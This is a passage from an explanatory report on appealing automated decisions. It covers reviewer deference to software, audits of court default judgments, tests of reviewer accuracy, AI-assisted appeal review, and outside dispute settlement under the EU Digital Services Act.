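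Joan's reviewer can't verify the £700 by reading the payroll match again. She has to compare the date of birth on the bakery's record with Joan's, or phone the bakery. If the reviewer still can't tell, she should be able to ask for more information instead of guessing. Du and colleagues built this outcome into their software, which shows which check is missing. An agency that copies the idea should first collect whatever information it can get itself, because Joan would struggle to prove that she has never worked at the bakery.

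The reviewer then decides the case afresh, without asking whether the clerk's decision was reasonable at the time. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on an AI system's advice if they had to decide before seeing it. Joan's reviewer knows that the agency stopped the payment, but the agency can hide the program's output and the clerk's note until she has written down her own finding. She finds an income of £900, which is below the £1,200 limit.

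Her letter explains what she checked, what she found about the £700 and what the agency will change. If she had refused the appeal, the letter would have had to answer each of Joan's points and tell her where she could go next.

The agency then has to carry out the ruling by confirming that Joan can keep the £500, removing the bakery wages from her record and stopping the program from matching them to her again in June. It also has to send the correction to any other office that received the wrong income. Staff should keep the case open until they have checked that all of this has happened.

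### Why reviewers miss errors

In many reviews, unlike Joan's, the reviewer may have too little time, defer to the software, lack the authority to disagree with it, or have no information beyond what it used.

Reviewers can miss serious errors when they have too little time, as the largest trial court in the United States, in Los Angeles, shows. It handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, which are rulings for the creditor because the debtor hasn't responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted one. In 4% of them, defects such as a debt too old to sue over should have prevented any judgment. In 10% the amount should have been lower, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have had to amend first. Court attorneys spend about four minutes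 on each case, checking more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages. The research assistants who did the audit needed 14 minutes per case. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none on the grounds that the audit covered, although six had defects serious enough for rejection.

Giving reviewers more time may not make them defer less to software. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, cites some experiments in which time pressure made people rely more on automation and others in which it made them rely less.

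Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how far people defer to racially biased AI in hiring. They analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, who had four minutes for each job to pick three of five applicants to interview. Two white applicants and two from another group had similar qualifications, and the fifth was unqualified. Without AI, or with recommendations that favoured neither group, participants chose white and non-white applicants about equally. When a simulated AI recommended only one group for a high-status job, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time, whichever group it was. Some participants who rated the recommendations as poor still shifted their choices towards them.

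The qualified applicants were equally good, so participants lost nothing obvious by following the recommendation. The experiment shows that people pass on a program's bias when they have no strong reason to choose otherwise, but not that they would accept a plainly worse applicant.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between applicants in twelve pairs, either alone, with a fair AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a discriminatory AI that used them. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. They followed neither closely, choosing the applicant with a clearly better grade only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned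 more money by always following the AI. Their own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices as much with AI as without it.

The reviewers therefore let through some of the software's bias and added some of their own. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. The professionals asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation, which is a reason to give reviewers written grounds of appeal.

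Older research also found that deference to algorithms varied widely. According to the review *Man and machine* (2026), people in a 2019 laboratory study changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, while judges in a later study followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time.

Even a little extra effort can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with an automated system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checking an AI system's annotations corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. Benefits caseworkers who use a tool called Avola have the final say on each claim, but a civil society worker interviewed for *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) pointed out that the public record doesn't show the conditions they work under. They may be short of time, and they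 have to justify any departure from the tool's recommendation in a written report, which quality assurance staff then check. If caseworkers can agree with one click but have to write a report to disagree, they will have a reason to agree even when they have doubts. An agency that wants written reasons should ask for them whether caseworkers accept or reject the recommendation.

Reviewers' beliefs about the software's accuracy also affect whether they look for other evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment on checking draft briefs, 30% of which contained an error. When the instructions put the error rate at 3%, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When the instructions gave the true rate, reviewers looked something up in all 40. Wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs with the false rate and in none with the true one. Reviewers corrected every wrong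 figure that their lookups exposed. A deployer should therefore tell its reviewers the software's true error rate and make the source documents easy to open.

Some evidence is more encouraging. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in which child protection workers decided which reports to investigate. With an algorithm's support, the workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without following its predictions mechanically, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. Training or selection may help too. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a sample from the US military academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds of following wrong AI advice on easy tasks than members of the public, after adjustment for age, sex and some other differences. The two groups differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't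 establish why the West Point group was more careful.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on human oversight uses artificial checking tasks. The hiring experiments also test people who see a recommendation before anyone has objected to it. Joan's reviewer starts with a specific complaint about the £700, which gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the program and a place to look. Reviewers may therefore do better on appeals, but none of these experiments tests whether they do.

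### When sensible corrections add up badly

Corrections that are good individually can have an unwelcome combined effect. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) considers employment offices where software recommends who should get training and local caseworkers make the final decision. The officials who choose the software may want to balance accurate predictions against a social goal, such as equal access for different groups, but each caseworker sees only some of the people affected.

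Researchers simulated caseworkers correcting a model that used 506 records of Boston housing to predict whether homes in an area were worth more than the median. They penalised the model if its predictions varied with the proportion of Black residents or with property tax rates. The simulated caseworkers then changed some predictions to match the recorded answers. Accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, but the penalty for race rose from 6.65 to 7.99 and the one for tax from 3.40 to 3.56, where higher means less equal. The recorded answers reflected existing inequality, so each correction made the overall pattern more like the one officials had wanted to change.

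Under a different strategy, each caseworker pursued the social goals within their own group but could not see the totals. This improved the measure for race to 5.94 but worsened the measure for tax to 3.88.

The simulation is weak evidence about real reviewers. The changes are small compared with the statistical uncertainty, especially for tax. The original model did worse than guessing, which would be right about half the time when the dividing line is the median. The simulation shows that the problem is possible, but not how often it occurs.

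A reviewer shouldn't refuse valid appeals to protect a group average. Joan earned £900 and qualifies for the payment, however granting her appeal affects the agency's statistics. Instead, the body responsible for the policy should receive regular counts of reversals by group and by ground of appeal, and change the policy if the reversals are undermining its aims.

### Detecting a rubber stamp

A deployer can't tell from the agreement rate alone (the share of cases in which reviewers agree with the software) whether its reviewers are doing their job. In an invented example, two reviewers each wrongly reverse 1% of correct decisions. One checks software that is wrong in 10% of cases and catches 40% of its errors, so she disagrees with it in 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 4.9% of cases. The other checks software that is wrong in 4% of cases and catches every error, so he disagrees with it in 0.04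 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 5.0% of cases. Both agree with the software about 95% of the time, but she misses 60% of its errors. A high agreement rate is a reason to investigate, as is a sudden change in the rate or a large gap in rates between reviewers with similar cases.

The time spent on each case gives some further evidence of whether the review was thorough. The deployer can ask careful staff to review a sample without a deadline and use their times as a benchmark, as the Los Angeles audit in effect did with its 14 minutes. A review shorter than the time needed to read the file can't have been thorough. A long review may only mean that the reviewer left the file open without working on it, which the deployer can check in the log of opened documents.

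An agency can directly measure how many errors its reviewers catch by placing files with known mistakes among the ordinary ones. If it plants 50 errors and the reviewers find 20, the detection rate is 40% (invented figures). With only 50 errors, that estimate is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. The files must be fictional or copies, and the agency must remove them before anyone acts on them, so that no real claimant loses money because of a test.

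The planted mistakes should resemble those the software makes. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The original errors were so basic that the test soon became too easy for AI models. To make it harder, its creators had to delete information as well as insert mistakes. An agency could similarly remove a payslip from a file and see whether the reviewer notices.

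Even then, the result may be too optimistic. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on a language model's answers from databases. Checks that relied on an AI judge stopped 70–90% of planted errors, but the full system stopped only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. If human reviewers show a similar gap, those who catch 40% of planted errors catch fewer than 40% of real ones.

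The test must include correct decisions too, because a reviewer who reversed everything would catch every planted error. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend a measure from signal detection theory that takes account of false alarms:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

A reviewer's score is $z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$. The hit rate is the share of planted errors that she catches, the false-alarm rate is the share of correct decisions that she reverses, and $z$ converts a proportion into its position on a normal curve. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors and reverses 5% of correct decisions scores −0.25 + 1.64 = 1.39. A reviewer who reverses 40% of both wrong and correct decisions scores zero, because she can't tell them apart. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct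 cases gives a standard error of about 0.25 in their example, so small differences between reviewers may be due to chance.

They also suggest testing the same people with and without the software. If reviewers using it do worse than expected from its output and their own skill, they may be deferring to it. If their unaided score falls from year to year, they may be losing the skill. A colonoscopy study they cite found that doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards, although the study's design couldn't rule out other causes. Gan and Gan point to American nuclear reactor operators, who must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their active status. A benefits agency could likewise require each reviewer to decide some appeals without software.

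### A person, an AI or both

AI can also review appeals. The best direct comparison comes from the Los Angeles project, in which Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks debt files against legal requirements and quotes the passages it relies on. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed twelve cases. Half of the students used the assistant. The table gives the share of correct answers, and its top row is the simple average across the seven requirements.

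| Requirement | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all seven | 88% | 93% | 94% |
| Date of last payment, and whether the debt is too old | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students with the assistant were also about 26% faster on each requirement. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some on requirements that unaided students got right. On average, students with the assistant beat the AI alone by only about one percentage point, a difference that may be due to chance.

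The results for the most serious errors are less certain because there were so few such cases. Each group did eleven reviews of cases that should have failed outright, and unaided students rejected eight while assisted students rejected nine. The students had ten minutes per case, while court staff have about four. Worledge and colleagues think the court's staff might gain more in accuracy because they have less time, but experienced staff might also use the tool differently.

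The quoted passages probably matter. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase reliance on wrong advice, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the task. A student can check a quoted date against its source page in seconds. But AI support doesn't always save time. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five people who reviewed AI-generated video advertisements took a median of 4.1 minutes with an AI's findings on screen and 2.9 without. They accepted 75% of its findings about the product, although its precision against labels from a blind review was only 46%.

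Du and colleagues tested an AI system for reviewing sellers' appeals. It compares each case with past ones in which senior reviewers reversed a rejection, and identifies which checks are still missing. A language model alone matched the senior reviewers' decisions in 70.8% of test cases. This rose to 87.5% when the model could request more information, and to 95.8% when it was also given the past cases in structured form.

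These percentages come from a very small test. The paper describes 27 test cases, but the three figures correspond exactly to 17, 21 and 23 correct answers out of 24. The full system therefore got only two more cases right than the simpler one, and its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to nearly 100%.

The live trial that began in January 2026 is stronger evidence. The system agreed with the senior reviewers in 132 of 136 appeals, or 97.1%, although the paper elsewhere gives 96.3%. It never approved a seller whom the human reviewer kept blocked. Du and colleagues attribute all the disagreements to checks the system couldn't make, and say that it correctly asked for more information. But their table implies that the system rejected one seller whom the human reviewer reinstated, which is the most important kind of mistake for a scheme meant to find wrongful suspensions.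 And because the study measures agreement with senior reviewers, it can't reveal errors that they and the system share.

AI does very well at applying a clear rule to agreed facts. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a hypothetical car accident case that 61 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied which side seemed more sympathetic, where the accident happened, and whether the law was a strict rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 made no legal errors and followed the law significantly more often than the judges. *Judge AI* (2026), a similar experiment, found that a language model followed precedent more closely than judges, much as law students did. The study leaves open whether this makes the model a better or worse judge.

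A model that applies rules strictly is a better reviewer for most appeals about a misapplied rule. If it reads the wage rule correctly, it would count Joan's delayed March wage in March, even if her letter aroused little sympathy. Strictness is less welcome when a policy allows exceptions for hardship, because the reviewer has to judge how bad someone's situation is.

An AI reviewer can also share the errors of the system it checks. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The points raised by two AI reviewers overlapped 21.0% of the time, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found, by contrast, that different models caught surprisingly different planted errors. Using a different model for the review is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't replace new information,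 because every model that reads that Joan earned £1,600 will uphold the stop.

People may also want a human reviewer for reasons other than accuracy, such as needing to explain something that the form has no space for or wanting someone to take responsibility for the answer. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, found that explanations and a chance to appeal made decisions seem fairer to those affected. One of her studies found no clear effect of human oversight, but a later one found that human intervention made decisions seem fairer. A reviewer with no power to change the decision might have the same effect on perceptions, so claimants' satisfaction doesn't prove that a deployer's reviews work.

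AI can sensibly gather the documents, quote the relevant passages and list the missing checks, while a person makes every refusal. The person should record a provisional view before seeing the AI's recommendation. AI could grant clear appeals without human review, which would get money to people like Joan sooner. In the e-commerce trial, this arrangement would have sent the wrongly rejected seller to a human reviewer.

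Automatic approvals need their own checks, since fraudsters will learn which documents the program accepts. To show that errors are rarer than a given rate, a deployer needs a run of error-free checks, and *Counting the Bandages* estimates its length as roughly three divided by that rate. The e-commerce system's 47 correct approvals support a claim that fewer than about 6% are wrong. To show that fewer than 1% are wrong, the platform would need about 300 correct approvals in a row.

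## Choosing who runs the review

Joan's reviewer took no part in stopping the payment, but she works for the agency that stopped it, and the agency decides whether to promote her. An outside reviewer would be freer to disagree with the agency, but he would have to ask it for Joan's file and might wait months to get it. The agency might then ignore his ruling.

There are five main kinds of reviewing body. An internal appeals unit is part of the deployer. An industry-funded board is separate from the company that chose to create and fund it. An independent dispute body decides individual cases under rules set by law. The fourth kind includes ombudsmen, who investigate complaints of unfair treatment and usually recommend a remedy, and regulators, who enforce the law against deployers. The fifth includes courts and tribunals. Both give binding judgments, but tribunals are less formal and specialise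 in one kind of dispute, such as benefits.

| | Internal unit | Industry-funded board | Independent dispute body | Ombudsman or regulator | Court or tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independence** | Weak, unless it has its own management and budget | Depends on how secure its money is | Good, though it may need a steady flow of cases to survive | Strong | Strongest |
| **Access to the file** | Direct | Whatever the company agrees to supply | On request | Usually a legal power to demand it | Can order disclosure |
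| **Expertise** | Knows the system, and may share its blind spots | Outside experts on policy and rights | Specialists in one kind of dispute | Administration or one industry | Law, with expert witnesses on software |
| **Speed** | Hours to weeks | Often months | Weeks to months | Months to years | Months to years |
| **Cost to the person** | None | None | None, or a small fee | None | Nothing at some tribunals, heavy legal fees in some courts |
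| **Capacity** | Millions of cases | Dozens | Thousands | Many complaints, few full investigations | Limited by judges' time |
| **Power to bind** | Full, because the deployer is changing its own decision | Whatever the company has promised | Varies, and none over online platforms in the EU | Ombudsmen mostly recommend, regulators can order and fine | Full, and some courts can strike down a rule |

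These features are typical, but individual bodies depart from them. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, for instance, can bind a bank if the customer accepts its decision.

An internal unit can open any record, but it sometimes has to judge its own employer. Du and colleagues describe a case in which Amazon penalised a seller because a customer had received food three months out of date. Amazon had handled storage and delivery, so its reviewers had to work out whether the seller or its own warehouse was at fault. The seller won at the third stage of appeal, after 107 days.

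Ombudsmen don't have that conflict of interest, but even if they can demand documents, the ones they need may never have been written. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* describes what could happen if someone complained to an ombudsman about Avola, the benefits tool. The municipality could hand over an impact assessment that mentions "legal tests" before launch but doesn't describe them. The ombudsman couldn't check whether the software followed the law, and a claimant who went to court would lack the same evidence.

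Regulators hear from many people but decide few individual cases. Germany's coordinator for the EU's platform rules received 3,321 submissions in 2025, according to heise online's *DSA Report*. Of these, 2,033 concerned possible breaches, and the office passed 237 cases to Ireland, where companies such as Meta and Google have their European headquarters. The coordinator's parent agency, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), lists poor reasons for restrictions among the most common complaints. Such complaints can show a regulator where a platform is failing, but a user who wants an account restored usually needs to go to a different body.

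### An internal unit with a way out

No single body does well on every row of the table, so it makes sense to combine several. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) proposes that private deployers set up an internal appeals unit with "structural separation and standards", and that people who lose there can take the case to an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. For public agencies, it proposes administrative or judicial review based on the record.

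Abiri doesn't specify what separation involves. At a minimum, the head of the unit should report to the organisation's board, not to the department whose decisions the unit reviews. The unit also needs a budget that managers can't cut after an embarrassing ruling, and its staff shouldn't have targets for how many decisions they uphold.

He says the deployer should publish short deadlines, and that its silence shouldn't count as a refusal. Reviewers must answer a person's substantial points, and they need guaranteed access to the record, including material about the model where the reasons depend on it. A public register should list appeals, outcomes and any changes to the rules that followed. The deployer must not be able to choose which cases the reviewers hear.

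Abiri's argument is about legitimacy, by which he means whether people accept that an organisation has the right to decide about them. He draws on research showing that people accept decisions more readily after a hearing and an explanation. That research doesn't show that his two-stage design corrects more errors, and he hasn't tested the design. But the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a similar design, and platforms have been using it for almost three years.

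### Articles 17, 20 and 21

The DSA regulates online services that host other people's content. Three of its articles follow a user from the decision to the outside review.

Article 17 requires a platform that restricts someone's content or account to send them a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts and the law or term of service the platform relied on, whether software helped find the content or decide about it, and how the user can challenge the decision.

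Article 20 requires platforms to run a free internal complaint system that accepts complaints for at least six months after a decision. People who reported a post can also use it if the platform left the post up. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and it may not decide complaints solely by automated means.

Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a dispute settlement body, an outside organisation certified by a national regulator. Users choose the body and don't have to complain to the platform first. The body must be independent and expert, may not link its members' pay to the outcome, and normally has 90 days to decide. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the ruling doesn't bind the platform, and either side can still go to court.

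Small companies are mostly exempt from Articles 20 and 21. Neither article covers Joan's agency, or a bank's refusal of a loan.

### Millions of internal appeals, thousands outside

Platforms handle almost all appeals internally. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users contested 165 million decisions through internal systems in two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

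An internal system can handle these numbers and still review appeals poorly. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that people who appealed on Facebook and Instagram couldn't explain why or supply evidence, so Meta's reviewers would have had much the same material as before. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Meta has four months to add a text box for the user's reasons and let people attach up to three files.

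Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) has the most detailed figures on outside review. The Centre, a dispute settlement body in Dublin that covers six large platforms, checks whether a decision followed the platform's own policies, including any exceptions for human rights. A user who objects to the policy itself is therefore in the same position as the carer, whose reviewer can only check whether she worked too few hours.

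Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't supply it within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision, which is a ruling for the user. If the post is still up, the Centre can sometimes follow the user's link and judge the post anyway.

| Type of dispute | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Share of those overturned | Default decisions |
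|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspended | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| Content removed | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Content left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| **All** | **About 12,400** | **2,907** | **59%** | **7,378** |

The bottom row consists of 1,714 decisions overturned and 1,193 upheld after review. Default decisions made up 72% of the total, and most of them concerned suspended accounts, where users often have the most to lose. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes.

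A platform doesn't have to act on a default decision in the user's favour. The Centre hears every week from frustrated users who won this way.

A decision took 65 days on average, which is quick by court standards. In that time, the invented courier whose account a delivery platform suspended, losing €500 a week, would lose about €4,600 in income.

### Why 59% is not the platforms' error rate

We can't tell from the Centre's figures whether platforms get most decisions wrong, because people don't appeal at random. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and 2% of them are wrong (the numbers in this example are invented). One in 100 of the 20,000 people it treated wrongly appeals to an outside body, compared with one in 7,000 of the 980,000 it treated correctly. The body receives 200 good complaints and 140 bad ones. If it judges every case correctly, it overturns 59% of the decisions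 it reviews, although only 2% of all the platform's decisions were wrong.

The Centre's cases are also an unusual mix. Just under half of those it reviewed involved posts that users had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up. More than 1,000 of the 2,907 cases came from three campaigning organisations, which know the policies and look for breaches. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of those cases. Without them, the overall overturn rate would be about 54%.

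Platforms also influenced the figure by supplying some files and not others. Nobody knows how the Centre would have ruled on the 7,378 cases it decided by default. Counting them as overturned would give a rate of 88%, but most of that would reflect missing files rather than mistakes. The Centre reviewed few suspensions and decided most of them in the platforms' favour.

The Centre can also be wrong, or reasonably disagree with a platform about a vague rule. Its 59% figure does show that platforms made many decisions that an independent reader of their policies would reverse. To estimate how common such decisions are, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of platforms' decisions.

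### Rulings that a platform can ignore

User Rights, a dispute settlement body in Berlin, tracks how platforms handle content after it rules. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports the 2025 figures. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. The overall rate was 64.9%.

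This measure favours platforms because it counts cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, leaving it nothing to change, and cases in which the platform conceded before any ruling. Another measure is how often complainants got what they asked for, which was 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which has an interest in how these numbers look, but the Centre has had a similar experience. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on complaints from the three campaigning organisations, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

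The same body, applying the same law, got very different results from TikTok and Meta. The two companies' cases may differ, but a gap this large suggests that compliance depends mainly on whether the company wants to cooperate.

In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, Hughes (2026), who runs the Centre, argues that rulings matter even when they aren't binding, because platforms have to consider them in good faith and many rulings together can reveal a recurring fault. The DSA also names compliance with the rulings as one way for the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create. These are good reasons to collect and publish the rulings, but they are less help to a person whose account is still closed.

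Outside complaints can also get a decision changed before any ruling. User Rights starts by sending the user's explanation to the platform and asking it to reconsider. The platform changed its decision at that point in 35.8% of completed cases, though the share ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. Users whose cases ended this way needed an outside body only to get the platform to read their complaint, which its internal system should already have done.

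### The platforms' replies

Platforms deny that they are simply refusing to cooperate. During the Centre's first reporting period, which ended in August 2025, YouTube sent it no content, and the Centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes. According to the news report *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, a YouTube spokesperson said the Centre lacked the privacy protections YouTube needed before it could share users' data. YouTube also pointed to its own appeals system.

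The privacy concern is legitimate. A suspended account may contain other people's messages and photographs, and a platform that sends them to the wrong place breaks data protection law. But YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun sending content, so the two could solve this problem. A regulator could save time by approving one standard agreement and one secure channel for all the settlement bodies. Eder and colleagues report that in Austria, where the settlement body is part of the media and telecoms regulator RTR, platforms' complicated registration procedures hindered cooperation in about 44% of admissible cases.

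Some files are missing simply because the platform can't find the post. Courthouse News reports that TikTok often gave the Centre this explanation. Without the post, a platform can't defend its decision to punish someone for it.

Platforms also dispute what Article 21 covers. YouTube says comments fall outside the DSA. Some platforms have told the Centre that the article doesn't cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules, but the Centre disagrees. Users misjudge what the article covers too. User Rights rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, and about half of those rejections were because it considered the dispute outside Article 21. Hungary's body turned away people whose accounts had been suspended after a hack because it could find no separate decision for them to challenge.

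The reviewing body should decide whether it can hear a case, because a deployer given that decision can escape review by reading the law narrowly. If either side objects, a court should settle the point. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, lists eligibility as one of five problem areas, along with exchanging information, fees, carrying out decisions, and telling users that dispute settlement bodies exist.

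### Who pays, and for what

The idea behind Article 21 came partly from a laboratory experiment. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes how Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec had people play a game that imitated content moderation. Adding an outside dispute process made the platform's decisions more accurate. In the game, however, the ruling was binding and the complainant paid a fee that was "not negligible". The platform refunded the fee and paid for the process only if it lost.

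The fee makes people think about whether they are likely to win. Let $p$ be a user's chance of winning, $V$ what winning is worth to them, and $f$ the refundable fee. Complaining is worthwhile when

$$pV > (1-p)f, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{f}{V+f}$$

If restoring a post is worth €20 to its author and the complaint fee is €10, refunded if she wins (invented figures), she should complain only when her chance of winning is above a third. Without a fee, any chance of winning makes complaining worthwhile, ignoring the effort of filling in the form.

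The arrangement also affects the platform's costs. A platform that pays only when it loses saves money by avoiding errors, whereas one that pays for every case spends as much on a disputed decision that was correct as on one that was wrong.

The DSA kept little of this design. Its final text made rulings non-binding and user fees optional and nominal. In September 2026, users could choose among eleven certified bodies, so a body that charged would lose cases to one that didn't. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never collected it. Hungary's body charged about €10 until its regulator abolished the fee in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues report that every body is now free to users and that platforms pay regardless of who wins, which they argue rewards quantity over quality.

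All three are from the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an industry group whose members include platforms that pay these fees. The group also complained of rising costs and uneven expertise in a paper covered by MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025). Sullivan and colleagues offer no evidence that free access has produced worse rulings, and they call for a study of whether it has. Their point about incentives is still reasonable, because a body that earns money on each case and competes for users has a reason to take many cases and to be known for siding with users.

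Another payment arrangement would make this worse. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened in September to handle disputes about illegal content, has announced that platforms "will pay the costs for decisions found against them". If it collects nothing for other decisions, it will earn money only when users win.

Charging users would fix part of the problem but shut out people who can't spare €10. It would be better for the regulator to charge platforms a levy based on their size, pay each body a fixed budget, and assign cases in rotation. The bodies then couldn't earn more by attracting users or pleasing platforms. The levy could rise with the number of rulings against a platform, which would restore the incentive from the experiment.

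### Private judges of speech

Some critics object in principle to letting private organisations rule on what people may say. Ruschemeier, Quintais and colleagues (2024), in *Brave New World*, describe Article 21 as creating "private quasi-courts". Dispute settlement bodies lack the guarantees of real courts, where judges have secure posts, sit in public and answer to higher courts. A wrong ruling could silence someone or expose someone else to abuse. According to Sullivan and colleagues, this fear is why the EU made the rulings non-binding.

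Few people will sue over one post, so without outside review the platform would usually have the final say. The Commission found that in the first half of 2025, platforms took 99% of moderation decisions to enforce their own terms rather than to remove content reported as illegal. An outside reviewer who applies those terms takes nothing away from the courts. The objection is stronger when a body such as Impress decides whether a post is illegal, because that is a question of public law.

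The EU could make one kind of ruling binding without running into this objection. If a platform can't or won't produce the post for which it closed an account, it should have to reopen the account. That ruling doesn't require anyone to judge speech. Platforms would need an exception allowing them to show material to the regulator instead if they can't lawfully share it or it poses a serious danger. Some version of this rule could become law, since the European Commission opened an evaluation of the DSA on 4 December 2026, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*. The evaluation will cover internal complaints and outside settlement, and is due by November 2027.

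Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known review body that a company created for itself. Meta funds it through a trust and has promised to follow its rulings on individual posts. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Appeals Centre Europe doesn't do in its decisions. Meta has to respond to these recommendations within 60 days but may reject them. It publishes the status of each one twice a year.

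The Board chooses a few dozen cases a year from a very large number of appeals, so it can clarify a rule but can't offer most users a remedy. Abiri credits it with making Meta more transparent. He also cites the legal scholar Evelyn Douek on how relying on the company can limit a board's independence, its access to data and the effect of its rulings. Meta defined the Board's powers, and a court can't be sure they will last.

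A review body can take money from industry and still rule against it. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the Centre started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust, and so indirectly with Meta's money. Among the cases it was able to review, it overturned 55% of Facebook's removals and 71% of Instagram's decisions to leave posts up. Whether a company can cut off a body's income, limit its cases or withhold files matters more to its independence than where its money comes from.

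### Matching the body to the decision

For numerous decisions that each do little harm, such as hiding a comment, a separate internal unit should handle nearly all appeals. It is the only body in the table that can hear millions of cases, and it can reverse a mistake the same day. An outside body should take the remaining disputes and publish how often each deployer follows its rulings. People can tolerate a non-binding ruling about a comment, and a court case would take too long to help.

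Suspending an account may interrupt one person's hobby and cut off another's whole income on the same platform, but Article 21 gives both people the same non-binding review. The outside ruling should bind the deployer when people earn their living through the account. Disputes over loans and insurance also need a binding outside decision. The Financial Ombudsman Service is a good model because its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it, and a customer who rejects it can still go to court.

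In benefits and employment cases, the internal unit should review the decision first because it is fast, but its ruling must never be final. Joan needs her £500 before 1 June, and only the agency can pay her by then. If the agency refuses, she should be able to go to a free tribunal that can order it to hand over the payroll match and pay her. If she would otherwise lose her home, the agency should keep paying her until the tribunal decides. Employees need a similar route to a court or tribunal that can award lost wages or give them their jobs back.

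Decisions about liberty need a judge from the start, because a review that succeeds after 65 days can't give a defendant back the time spent in detention. If software rates a defendant as dangerous, a court should examine the score before ordering detention, or within hours if the police have already made an arrest.

The right to outside review should be in a statute, because policies written by the executive are easy to change. Gaikwad and colleagues describe how a 2024 memorandum told US federal agencies to offer notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal when they used AI. Its replacement in April 2025 kept appeals and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out. People may therefore have a right to appeal against an agency's use of AI without the agency having to tell them about it.

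## Who appeals and who does not

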